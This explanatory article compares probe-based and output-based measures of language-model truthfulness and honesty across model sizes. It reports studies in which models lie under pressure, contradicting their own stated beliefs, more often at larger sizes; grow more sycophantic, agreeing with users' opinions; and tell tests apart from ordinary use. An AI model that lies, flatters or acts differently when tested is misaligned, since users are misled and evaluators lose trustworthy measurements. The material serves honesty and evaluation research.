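# When internal and behavioral measures of a language model trend in opposite directions with scale

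## What do the two kinds of measure record, and when do their trends conflict?

Researchers can use internal or behavioral measures to study whether a large language model knows a fact, gives honest answers or recognizes a test. An internal measure is a score computed from the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it produces at each layer while processing text. A behavioral measure is a score computed from the model's outputs, meaning its text, its choices or the probabilities it gives to possible answers.

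Internal and behavioral measures often disagree, and the disagreement can change as models grow. Safety evaluators who score only a model's answers will misjudge it if its activations hold information that the answers leave out. Relying only on activations is also risky, because evaluators may mistake an artifact of the measuring method for a fact about the model.

Researchers use "diverge" loosely to mean that one model shows a gap between the two measures, that the gap grows with model size, or that one measure rises with size while the other falls. Clear cases of opposite trends are much rarer than gaps.

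### From a statement to an answer

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models prompts ending in text such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Each prompt starts with two solved examples, so the model will copy their format and continue with TRUE or FALSE.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a running sum, the "residual stream", to which every block adds its output. Most of the activations relevant here are states of that sum. After the last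 layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by the unembedding matrix, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model samples the next token from them.

A probe, usually a simple linear classifier, takes activations from an intermediate layer as its input. To choose which activations to probe, Marks and Tegmark ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They copied single activations from that run into the Chicago run and recorded how far the answer shifted toward TRUE. Three groups of activations mattered: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those just before the answer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they chose the layer 15 activations at the full stop that ends the statement.

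The logit margin comes later, at the last step before the model commits itself. Write h for the final vector and u for the unembedding's vectors for the two answer tokens:

m = logit(TRUE) − logit(FALSE) = (u_TRUE − u_FALSE) · h

Softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, so m also equals log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE). If the model can choose only between these two tokens and picks the more likely one, it answers TRUE when m is positive and FALSE when it is negative. Comparing the emitted text with an answer key then gives an accuracy score.

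The margin is a borderline case. *Inside-Out* (2025) counts a score as external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and as internal if it can use hidden states. By that rule the margin is behavioral, although a user who sees only the text cannot compute it.

### How a probe finds a direction

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects statements with known labels y (1 for true, 0 for false) and records the language model's activation x for each. The probe has one weight vector θ, and its output is p = sigmoid(θ · x), the form that *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) uses. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ, but not the language model, to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), which is large when p is far from y. In a typical recipe, from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the researcher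 takes the final token's activation at one layer, subtracts the mean over the dataset, trains the probe for 1,000 steps on 70% of the statements and tests it on the other 30%.

A difference-of-means direction needs no training at all:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation over true statements and μ⁻ the mean over false ones. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with true statements at (3, 1) and (5, 3) and false ones at (1, 2) and (1, 4). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 3), so θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (3, −1). To classify a new statement at (4, 3), we subtract the overall mean, (2.5, 2.5), to get (1.5, 0.5), then take the dot product with θ. The result is 4, which is positive, so the statement is classified as true.

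Logistic regression and difference of means can classify statements about equally well yet find directions that differ greatly in their effect on the model's answers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found logistic regression among the most accurate of four probe types, with difference of means reasonably close. Marks and Tegmark added each method's direction to the activations of false statements to see whether the model would label them TRUE. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements like true ones, the difference-of-means direction from city statements scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model, while the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13, even though the two probes had classified the test statements about equally well. A high probe score therefore shows that a linear probe can recover the label from the activations, but not that the model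 uses that direction when it answers. The wording alone would rarely be enough to recover the label, since *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found it close to useless on most truth datasets.

### AUROC on six cases

Most probe studies report AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Take six invented logit margins:

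| Statement | Label | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 5 |
| Toronto is in Canada | true | 4 |
| Hanoi is in Vietnam | true | 2 |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | 3 |
| Lima is in Poland | false | 1 |
| Denver is in Vietnam | false | 0.5 |

Three true and three false statements make nine true-false pairs. Paris and Toronto outrank all three false statements, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. Hanoi outranks Lima and Denver but not Chicago, which adds two more. The AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

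Every margin in the table is positive, though, so this model would answer TRUE all six times and score 50%. If we subtract 1.5 from each margin, it gets five of six right. The AUROC is 8/9 in both cases, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the margins.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. Its YES-minus-NO margin still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe tested on logical structures absent from its training data reached 0.964. Fitting a single cutoff on the margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the information was therefore already in the answer scores, but the threshold between YES and NO was badly placed. Comparing only the probe's AUROC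 with the original accuracy would wrongly suggest that almost none of this information reached the model's output.

### Gaps and trends

The gap is the internal measure minus the behavioral measure in one model, on the same items and preferably in the same units. *Inside-Out* sets a stricter test for what it calls hidden knowledge: the internal score must beat every possible external score by a clear amount. A trend is the change in one measure across models of increasing size. These invented figures, for a small, a medium and a large model, show four ways in which gaps and trends can combine:

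| Pattern | Internal | Behavioral | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise, gap narrows | 0.70, 0.80, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.84 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.04 |
| Both rise, gap widens | 0.60, 0.75, 0.92 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.26 |
| One levels off, the other moves | 0.75, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.10 |
| Opposite signs | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.62, 0.55 | 0.00, 0.18, 0.35 |

Strictly, the trends conflict only when one measure improves with scale while the other worsens. A widening gap between the measures is easy to mistake for a conflict, especially in a chart that plots only the gap, but the gap can widen while both measures steadily improve.

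A small change in scoring can move real data from one pattern to another. Villuri and colleagues ran their logic task on Qwen3 models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Probe AUROC rose from 0.964 to 0.989 and then leveled off, while the accuracy of free-form answers rose from 0.500 to 0.932 and then fell to 0.848. Accuracy fell because 113 of the largest model's 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. When the researchers forced a choice between the two tokens, accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.923 to 0.943, and the gap between the two measures narrowed with scale.

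Whether the two trends conflict can also depend on the range of model sizes compared. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Manek scored a difference-of-means direction by its best AUROC at any layer, then asked each model outright to classify the same 400 items. In the Gemma 2 family, both measures fall from 2 to 27 billion parameters, the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.586 and the accuracy from 0.770 to 0.507, so the trends agree, though their direction is surprising. In Qwen 2.5, the trends appear to conflict between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, where the AUROC rises from 0.711 to 0.792 and accuracy falls from 0.560 to 0.475. At 32 billion, however, the figures are 0.730 and 0.588, both slightly higher than at 0.5 billion. With 400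 items, an accuracy near one half has a standard error of about 0.025, so the 3-billion model's 0.475 could easily be the result of guessing. The trends may also depend on the prompts, since Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, was able to flip the sign of such a trend by changing only the prompts.

### Agreement on average, disagreement on single prompts

A probe and a model's answers can have the same average accuracy and still disagree on most prompts. If each is right on six prompts out of ten, they may be right on the same six, or they may both be right on only two and disagree on the other eight.

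*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that the answers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both now small and old models, often disagreed with probes of their internal states. On a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-J's answers were right 61.8% of the time and a probe was right 62.5% of the time, but the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. On science questions, the answers scored 84.1% and the probe 88.6%. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, which would be impossible if the probe were right every time the model's answer was.

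The same caution applies to comparisons across models. If both measures rise with size, their averages will correlate strongly across a set of models, perhaps only because larger models do better at most things. This correlation doesn't show that any one model answers correctly on the prompts where its probe scores are high. Statisticians call this the ecological inference problem. A correlation across countries, for example, can vanish or reverse among the people in them. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) traces the problem to a 1950 article by the sociologist William S. Robinson.

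### Truthfulness, honesty and belief

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A model is truthful when its statements match the facts, and honest when they match what it believes. A model that learned a wrong date and repeats it is honest but not truthful, while one that has the right date but gives another to please the user is neither. A larger model can thus become more truthful just by knowing more, with no change in honesty. Zou and colleagues also attribute low scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, largely to dishonesty, but this inference from truthfulness to honesty is less secure.

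Any measure of honesty has to establish what the model believes, which can be done with or without a probe. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask the model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, and count a lie if the statement contradicts the belief. Across 27 models, the accuracy of beliefs rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly), while honesty fell (−0.60).

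Those signs are opposite, but both scores come from outputs, so the conflict is between two behavioral measures and gives no direct evidence about activations. The scoring may also exaggerate the fall in honesty. Ren and colleagues define honesty as one minus the share of lies, and a model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot lie about it. This probably raises weaker models' honesty scores somewhat.

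Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict a model's responses. They gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases per domain, in medicine, a social deduction game and social science, and held back some of the responses for the test. The number ranked the held-back responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. If "belief" describes small models poorly, then a trend in honesty with scale compares large models, for which belief is fairly well defined, with small models, for which it is barely defined.

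### What "scale" can mean

Scale most often means parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in a model. Manek compares models of different parameter counts within Gemma 2 or Qwen 2.5, which is an advantage because models in one family usually share much of their training method. Ren and colleagues use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which grows with both parameter count and the amount of training text. Smolin and Wilder order models by a general capability index. Other studies compare successive generations of a product, where size, data and fine-tuning may all change at once.

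These orderings can differ. A recent small model may outperform an older one several times its size, so a measure that rises with capability could look flat against parameter count. Differences between developers can also distort a trend. Ren and colleagues drew their 27 models from five families and suspect that design decisions and fine-tuning account for much of the variation in honesty. If the developers with the most compute also trained their models to be more compliant under pressure, honesty would fall with compute even if size had no effect on it.

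## Do larger models represent truth better while answering no more truthfully?

On ordinary question-answering benchmarks, larger models usually both represent the truth better and answer more accurately. The best-known apparent exception is LLaMA-2-Chat, a family of chat models from 2023, on the TruthfulQA benchmark. The largest model's activations separated true from false answers much better than the smallest model's did. One common scoring method showed no improvement in the models' answers with size, while another showed a large improvement.

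Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA from questions likely to elicit common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues recount that early models did worse on it as they grew, which is known as inverse scaling. Training rewards a model for predicting human text, so a better predictor may give popular errors a higher probability. Still larger models later reversed the trend. Results also depended on the prompt. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists one earlier study in which the largest pretrained models were the least truthful, and another in which larger models were more accurate once researchers prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

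### The internal reading of LLaMA-2-Chat

In 2023, Zou and colleagues asked whether models fail TruthfulQA because they lack the right answer or because they have it and don't give it. They used the version in which each question has one correct answer among several options. Their internal measure works as follows:

1. Put a few example questions and answers into a template that asks the model to consider the truthfulness of the answer and breaks off at "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
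2. Record the activation at the last token, where the model is about to give its verdict.
3. Pair the examples at random, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and normalize the differences.
4. Find the direction along which these differences vary most, using principal component analysis.
5. Use a few labeled examples to decide which end of the direction means "true" and which layer to read.
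6. For each test question, take the dot product of every option's activation with the direction, and choose the option with the highest score.

The method finds whatever differs most among the examples, so the direction should track truthfulness if that is the main difference. Zou and colleagues say that a small fraction of their runs on other benchmarks may have done much worse because the examples differed more in something else. They tried three sets of examples: fifty science exam questions, five question-answer pairs that the 13-billion-parameter model wrote, and six sample questions from TruthfulQA's prompt, each with an added false answer.

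They also scored the models' outputs in two ways. Under standard scoring, the model's answer is the option whose text it gives the highest probability. For the rating method, they asked the model how truthful each option is, on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high". They gave the steps values from −1 to 1 and averaged them, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each step.

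| Accuracy on TruthfulQA (%) | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring (behavioral) | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Rating each answer (behavioral) | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| Internal reading, third example set | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 |

The internal reading gains 11.6 points from the smallest model to the largest, far more than its standard deviation between trials, which was 1.6 points at 7B and 0.9 at 70B. The dip at 13B is less certain. It appears with all three example sets when the layer is chosen using the labeled examples. But with the layer that did best on TruthfulQA itself, the third set's scores rise steadily, from 59.8 at 7B to 64.2 at 13B and 71.0 at 70B.

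### Did the larger models become less honest?

Zou and colleagues suggest that larger models may be less honest because the standard score doesn't rise with size. They reason that if honesty stayed constant, the standard score should rise roughly as the rating score does.

The first thing to check is whether the standard score went down at all. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error of the 7B model's score is

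√(0.31 × 0.69 / 817) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. The 7B and 70B scores differ by 1.1 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.3 if we treat the two scores as independent. (All the models answered the same questions, so the true error is probably a little smaller.) The 13B model does stand out, since it beats the 70B model by 6.0 points, or 2.6 standard errors. But a straight line through the three scores falls by only 2.6 points for each tenfold increase in size, with a standard error of 2.2. I.e. the standard score is flat, and the internal and behavioral trends don't have opposite signs.

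The rating method is also behavioral, which is a bigger problem for the inference. Its score rises by 27 points, more than twice as much as the internal reading. The gap between internal accuracy and standard scoring grows from 27.2 points at 7B to 39.9 at 70B, but the gap between internal accuracy and the ratings shrinks from 26.0 to 10.6. At 13B, the ratings score slightly higher than the internal reading from the first example set, 50.3 to 49.6. So the conflict is mostly between two behavioral measures, and Zou and colleagues compare only those two when they argue that honesty declines.

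The two behavioral measures could disagree even if the model isn't dishonest. In the rating method, the model judges an answer, while standard scoring measures how likely the model is to write that exact text. Standard scoring adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, which penalizes length. Suppose a false answer has five tokens, each with probability 0.5, and a true one has ten, each with probability 0.6. Their totals are −3.5 and −5.1, so the false answer scores higher even though each token of the true one was more likely. If correct answers to trick questions need more qualification, standard scoring will penalize them for the added length.

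Zou and colleagues have better evidence that honesty plays some role. They ran each input twice, once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once untruthfully, and added the difference in activations to the model's own activations as it processed the original question. Standard accuracy rose from 31.0% to 47.9% in the 7B model and from 35.9% to 54.0% in the 13B model, while prompting for truthful answers had not helped. The models' activations therefore contain something that can make their answers more truthful. This doesn't explain why the unmodified models scored badly, and without a 70B result we can't infer a trend with size.

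The internal reading also depends on the prompt. When Zou and colleagues added a random suggestion about how truthful the answer was, the 7B model's internal accuracy at the last token before the verdict fell from 53.9% to 37.9%, while its rating accuracy fell only from 32.2% to 27.3%. The effect nearly disappeared when they read the activation several tokens earlier, at the token "truth" in the template's word "truthfulness", where accuracy fell from 52.0% to 49.2%. The last-token activation probably partly reflects the verdict the model is about to give, so it may be less independent of behavior than the word "internal" implies.

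Zou and colleagues also compared internal readings with ordinary answers on five other benchmarks, which don't use trick questions. They used the base LLaMA-2 models, which have had no chat training. Both measures rose with model size on all five benchmarks, but at different rates. On RACE, a reading-comprehension test, the internal reading started slightly lower but ended higher, rising from 45.9% to 72.1% while answers rose from 46.2% to 52.4%. On CommonsenseQA, answers started lower but ended higher, rising from 57.8% to 78.5% while the internal reading rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

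### What kind of disagreement is it?

Even when a probe is more accurate than a model's answers, the model needn't be hiding anything. Liu and colleagues examined this for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by plotting each question according to two numbers, the probability that the model's answer gives to the correct option and the probability that the probe gives to it. They divided both axes into thirds and sorted the disagreements into three classes:

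- **Confabulation:** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe and the answers do well on different questions, for instance when one is confidently right and the other is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because this pattern is necessary for deception but doesn't establish it.

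If models often knew the truth and said something else, the third class, "deception", should be large. It was rare on two of the three datasets, BoolQ and SciQ, and most disagreements involved uncertainty in either the probe or the model's answer. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of "deception" cases only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims written by crowdworkers, and the probe was also often wrong there.

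Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's lead to better calibration. A calibrated predictor that reports 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time. The probe could learn this from many labeled examples, while the model answered without any. To make the comparison fairer, they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. In a talk on the work, co-author Stephen Casper said they had found the same with a probe trained for consistency instead of on labels.

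The point about training applies less to LLaMA-2-Chat, because Zou and colleagues used labels only to choose the sign and the layer. The point about uncertainty still applies, since average accuracy can't separate confident contradictions from near-guesses. In one of their examples, a model asked to report its exam grade gives the honest answer, D-, but only narrowly, with a probability of 39.8% for D and 37.3% for C. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign of potential dishonesty.

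CREAK also comes closest to showing a larger model that represents truth better but answers no more truthfully. From GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-J (6 billion), probe accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.0%, while answer accuracy went from 51.1% to 50.4%. I would not put much weight on this result, because it compares only two models, from different developers, and both answer at about chance. A badly placed cutoff between "true" and "false" could produce the same result. Liu and colleagues, who used one prompt per dataset, also expect that better prompts would change the results on CREAK in particular.

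### Lying under pressure

The MASK benchmark tests honesty more directly, by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Ren and colleagues built it around 1,500 propositions with known answers, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For yes-or-no propositions, they also check the model's belief with two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the statement with the belief and classifies the result as honest, a lie, or a third category for evasion and missing beliefs. Hand labels on 150 examples agreed with this pipeline 86.4% of the time.

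Missing beliefs in weaker models might explain why honesty fell as training compute rose (the rank correlation of −0.60). To check, Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the cases in which a model had no belief. The correlation was still negative but weaker. When they excluded these cases and used a stricter score, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts, they found no correlation.

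Their full results, which cover models up to February 2025, also allow comparisons within a family. The last column here is the number of lies divided by the number of lies and honest statements together, which removes both evasions and missing beliefs:

| Qwen2.5 Instruct | Accurate beliefs (%) | Lies (%) | Honest statements (%) | Lies among clear statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 49 |
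| 3B | 46.8 | 33.8 | 30.7 | 52 |
| 14B | 64.4 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 64 |
| 72B | 66.0 | 49.2 | 23.2 | 68 |

In this family, larger models know more but lie more often when they make a clear statement under pressure. LLaMA-2-Chat shows a much weaker version of the trend. From 7B to 70B, lies rise from 21.5% to 26.7% of cases, but honest statements also rise slightly, from 27.5% to 28.3%, because the larger model is less often evasive or without a belief. Among clear statements, the share of lies rises from 44% to 49%, a difference of just under two standard errors. Llama 3.1 shows no steady trend, with the 8B model lying in 23.5% of cases, the 70B in 43.5% and the 405B in 28.0%.

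So Zou and colleagues' suspicion about LLaMA-2-Chat gets only slight support from the same three models, while Qwen2.5 fits it well.

Behavioral honesty also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something, such as a raise you would lose by correcting a manager who praises you for a colleague's work. It compared the models' immediate choices with their choices after up to 64 sentences of reasoning. Reasoning made the honest option more likely across Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Comparing large models that reason first with small models that answer immediately could therefore make an effect of reasoning look like an effect of size.

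### Deception without pressure

A different test suggests that deception declines with model size. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models logic puzzles that offered no incentive to lie. For example, if Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice, then Lucy can't contact Alice, because the link from Brandon to Anna is missing. Wu and colleagues hide such breaks in chains of up to 80 people, then ask a shorter question that depends on the same missing link.

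Their deceptive behavior score is the probability that a model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, which they interpret as saying one thing while believing another. Their deceptive intention score is the logarithm of the model's accuracy on complete chains divided by its accuracy on broken ones. This score is zero if the model does equally well on both, and positive if the model tends to treat chains as complete. For both scores, they use reversed questions to cancel any general preference for "yes" or "no".

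Among the open models, both scores fell as parameter count rose, but only weakly. R² was 0.336 for behavior and 0.360 for intention, which corresponds to correlations of about −0.58 and −0.60. Wu and colleagues list only eight open models, and with so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. The models also come from six developers, so they differ in more than size.

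It is doubtful that these scores measure deception. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the behavior score alone can't distinguish deception from an inability to solve the long puzzle, so to tell them apart they rely on the two scores rising together as puzzles get harder. But a model that loses track of a long chain and treats it as complete would score high on both. A larger model loses track less often, so its scores would fall even if its honesty stayed the same. This may be why the trend is the opposite of the one in MASK, where the prompts give the model a motive to lie and the facts are usually easy to state.

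### Fewer false answers, more agreement with the user

The most recent of these measurements, published by Canale in October 2026, again uses TruthfulQA. Canale tested Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, following a preregistered analysis plan. Each question offered one true and one false answer, and Canale compared the probabilities of the two answer letters. The share of false answers fell with scale from 53%, about chance, to 12%. Scoring letters avoids the length penalty of standard scoring, but Qwen2.5 is also a newer family than LLaMA-2, so the different trend can't be attributed to the format alone.

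On another test, the same models became more sycophantic with size. When the prompt described a person and their opinion, the share of answers that matched the opinion rose from 61% to 96%. Most of the rise came from political questions, where agreeing with someone doesn't necessarily mean saying something false. The 2,000 test items also came from only 55 distinct questions. Still, as in MASK, one behavioral measure improved with size while another got worse.

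Canale then measured how much computation it takes to bring false answers down to 10% by training a small add-on while the model's own weights stay frozen. The computation needed scaled as N^−0.05, where N is the parameter count, with a 95% interval for the exponent of −0.39 to 0.22. Correcting the largest model therefore took about as much computation as correcting a small one. A replication on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters gave an exponent of −0.53.

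Much of this advantage comes from the starting point, since a model that gives 12% false answers is already almost at the target. When Canale instead asked each Qwen2.5 model to halve its own initial error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00. Easy correction would fit the idea that large models already encode the true answers, but Canale took no internal measurements. Canale also describes the result as being about truthfulness, not honesty.

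Larger Qwen2.5 base models choose true answers far more often than smaller ones in Canale's test, but larger chat-tuned Qwen2.5 models contradict their own stated beliefs more often in MASK.

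## Does the gap between what models encode and what they say grow with size?

The gap usually shrinks as models grow. When researchers test several sizes of one model family on facts or logic, the models' answers tend to improve faster than probe results, though the gap rarely closes. Its size depends heavily on which output score is compared with the probe. The clearest case of opposite trends comes from psycholinguistics, where larger models' final word predictions match human reading worse, while predictions taken from their inner layers match it better.

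### Hidden knowledge in three models

*Inside-Out*, by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, defines knowledge as the ability to rank answers. Take one question and a set of plausible answers, and pair every correct answer with every wrong one. For a given scoring method,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K is much like an AUROC computed within a single question. A model counts as having hidden knowledge only if an internal score has a higher average K than every external score, and the difference is statistically significant.

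Nobody can test every external score, so the researchers tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when prompted to judge whether the answer is correct. Their internal score comes from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

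One of their examples asks Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, so the two are easy to confuse. Pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Generation probability ranks the correct answer higher in only three of them, with 0.761 for "BMW" and 0.012 for "Volvo". Asking the model to verify each answer ranks five pairs correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly.

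The full test used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe beat the best external score for all four topics in all three models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). The average relative gap was 40%; an internal K of 0.70 and an external K of 0.50, for example, would give a gap of that size. On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

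This design can show that a gap exists but not how it changes with scale, because all three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues left out larger models because of the cost. Comparing models of different sizes across families could also be misleading, since the relative gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, which is nearly the same size.

A relative gap is also a poor measure of how the difference changes with model size. K can't exceed 1, so internal K can be 40% higher than external K only if external K is at most 1/1.4, or about 0.71. As larger models answer better, their relative gap must eventually shrink, whatever happens in their activations.

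### Mythology in 18 models

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026), a study of mythological names, does allow comparisons within model families. The researchers recorded who fills each of 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, in ten mythologies, and tested 18 open models of up to about 34 billion parameters.

For the behavioral measure, they gave the model a culture and a role and asked it to name the figure who fills that role. For the internal measure, they gave the model a sentence containing the figure's name and role but not the culture, and trained a linear probe to pick the culture out of ten. They also ran a multiple-choice version of the naming task, where the options were the figures who fill that role in each of the ten cultures. The table gives the smallest and largest model in each family.

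| Family | Probe | Multiple choice | Free answer | Probe minus free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.20 → 0.74 | 0.09 → 0.25 | 0.70 → 0.63 |
| Phi 4, 3.8B to 14B | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.20 → 0.31 | 0.63 → 0.55 |
| Gemma 4, 2B to 31B | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.41 → 0.95 | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.34 → 0.26 |
| Yi 1.5, 6B to 34B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.42 → 0.83 | 0.13 → 0.26 | 0.64 → 0.57 |
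| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.67 | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.63 → 0.56 |

In every family, both the probe and the free answers improve from the smallest model to the largest, and the gap between them narrows without closing. The narrowing within any one family could be noise, since the 95% interval for a single model's gap extends 0.05 to 0.08 either way. It is more convincing that the gap narrows in all five families. Gemma 4 is the weakest case, because the paper elsewhere gives the 31B model's output score as 0.36, and with that score the gap would barely narrow, from 0.34 to 0.33.

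The size of these gaps is harder to interpret. The probe predicts the culture from activations for the name, while in the free-answer task the model is given the culture and has to produce the name. Someone who can tell that "Ukko" sounds Finnish may still be unable to name the Finnish sky god. Spelling also helps identify the culture, since a classifier given only the letters of the names got 60% right.

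The multiple-choice task is a fairer comparison, because it has the same 10% chance level as the probe and supplies the names. On this measure, the gap disappears in the largest Phi and Yi models. In Gemma 4, the probe scores 0.20 higher than the answers at 2B but 0.26 lower at 31B.

A different gap, between choosing a name and producing it, does grow with size in all five families. It rises from 0.11 to 0.49 in Llama and from 0.29 to 0.57 in Yi, though Llama's starting point is artificially low because the 1B model hardly ever answered with an option letter. Recognition of these names improves faster with size than recall does. Choosing and producing are both behavioral measures, so this is not evidence of a growing gap between activations and outputs.

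The gap also narrows with size on TruthfulQA. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a linear probe to pick the correct option from the activations just before the answer. From Qwen3 4B to 32B, the model's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 79.5%, while the probe's rose by about 10 percentage points. The gap fell from roughly 23 points to 9.6.

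On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that Park and colleagues used in multiple-choice form, the probe and the 4B model's answers were about equally accurate (46.7% and 47.1%). At 14B, the model's answers were more accurate than the probe (63.5% and 56.6%). A linear probe's accuracy is therefore not an upper limit on what a model knows. Gaps on ordinary knowledge tests were small to begin with. For Qwen2.5 7B, the probe led by 21.3 points on TruthfulQA but by 0.2 on the science and math part of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. The gap on TruthfulQA may therefore not be typical of gaps in general.

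### Stored facts and recalled facts

A model that fails to state a fact may never have learned it, or may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these cases without reading activations. They gave a model the text of a Wikipedia page up to the point where the fact appears. If the model could complete the sentence, or answer a question placed there, they counted the fact as encoded. They counted it as known only if, without the surrounding text, the model also correctly answered four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse.

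In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model hadn't encoded fell from 85% at 1B to 23% at 27B. The share it had encoded but couldn't recall grew with size, to a peak of 40% when the model answered without reasoning first. The gap appears to widen with scale, but some widening was inevitable because the 1B model's gap couldn't exceed the 15% of facts it had encoded.

The definitions also create part of the gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each task and each question. It would encode 1 − 0.2² = 96% of facts but know only 0.8⁴ = 41%, even with no difference between storage and recall. Real successes are surely correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

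Reasoning helped models recall many facts that they had encoded but failed to recall directly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, frontier models at the time, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% directly, but only 11 to 12% with reasoning. Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may often be able to recall seemingly hidden knowledge in the right context.

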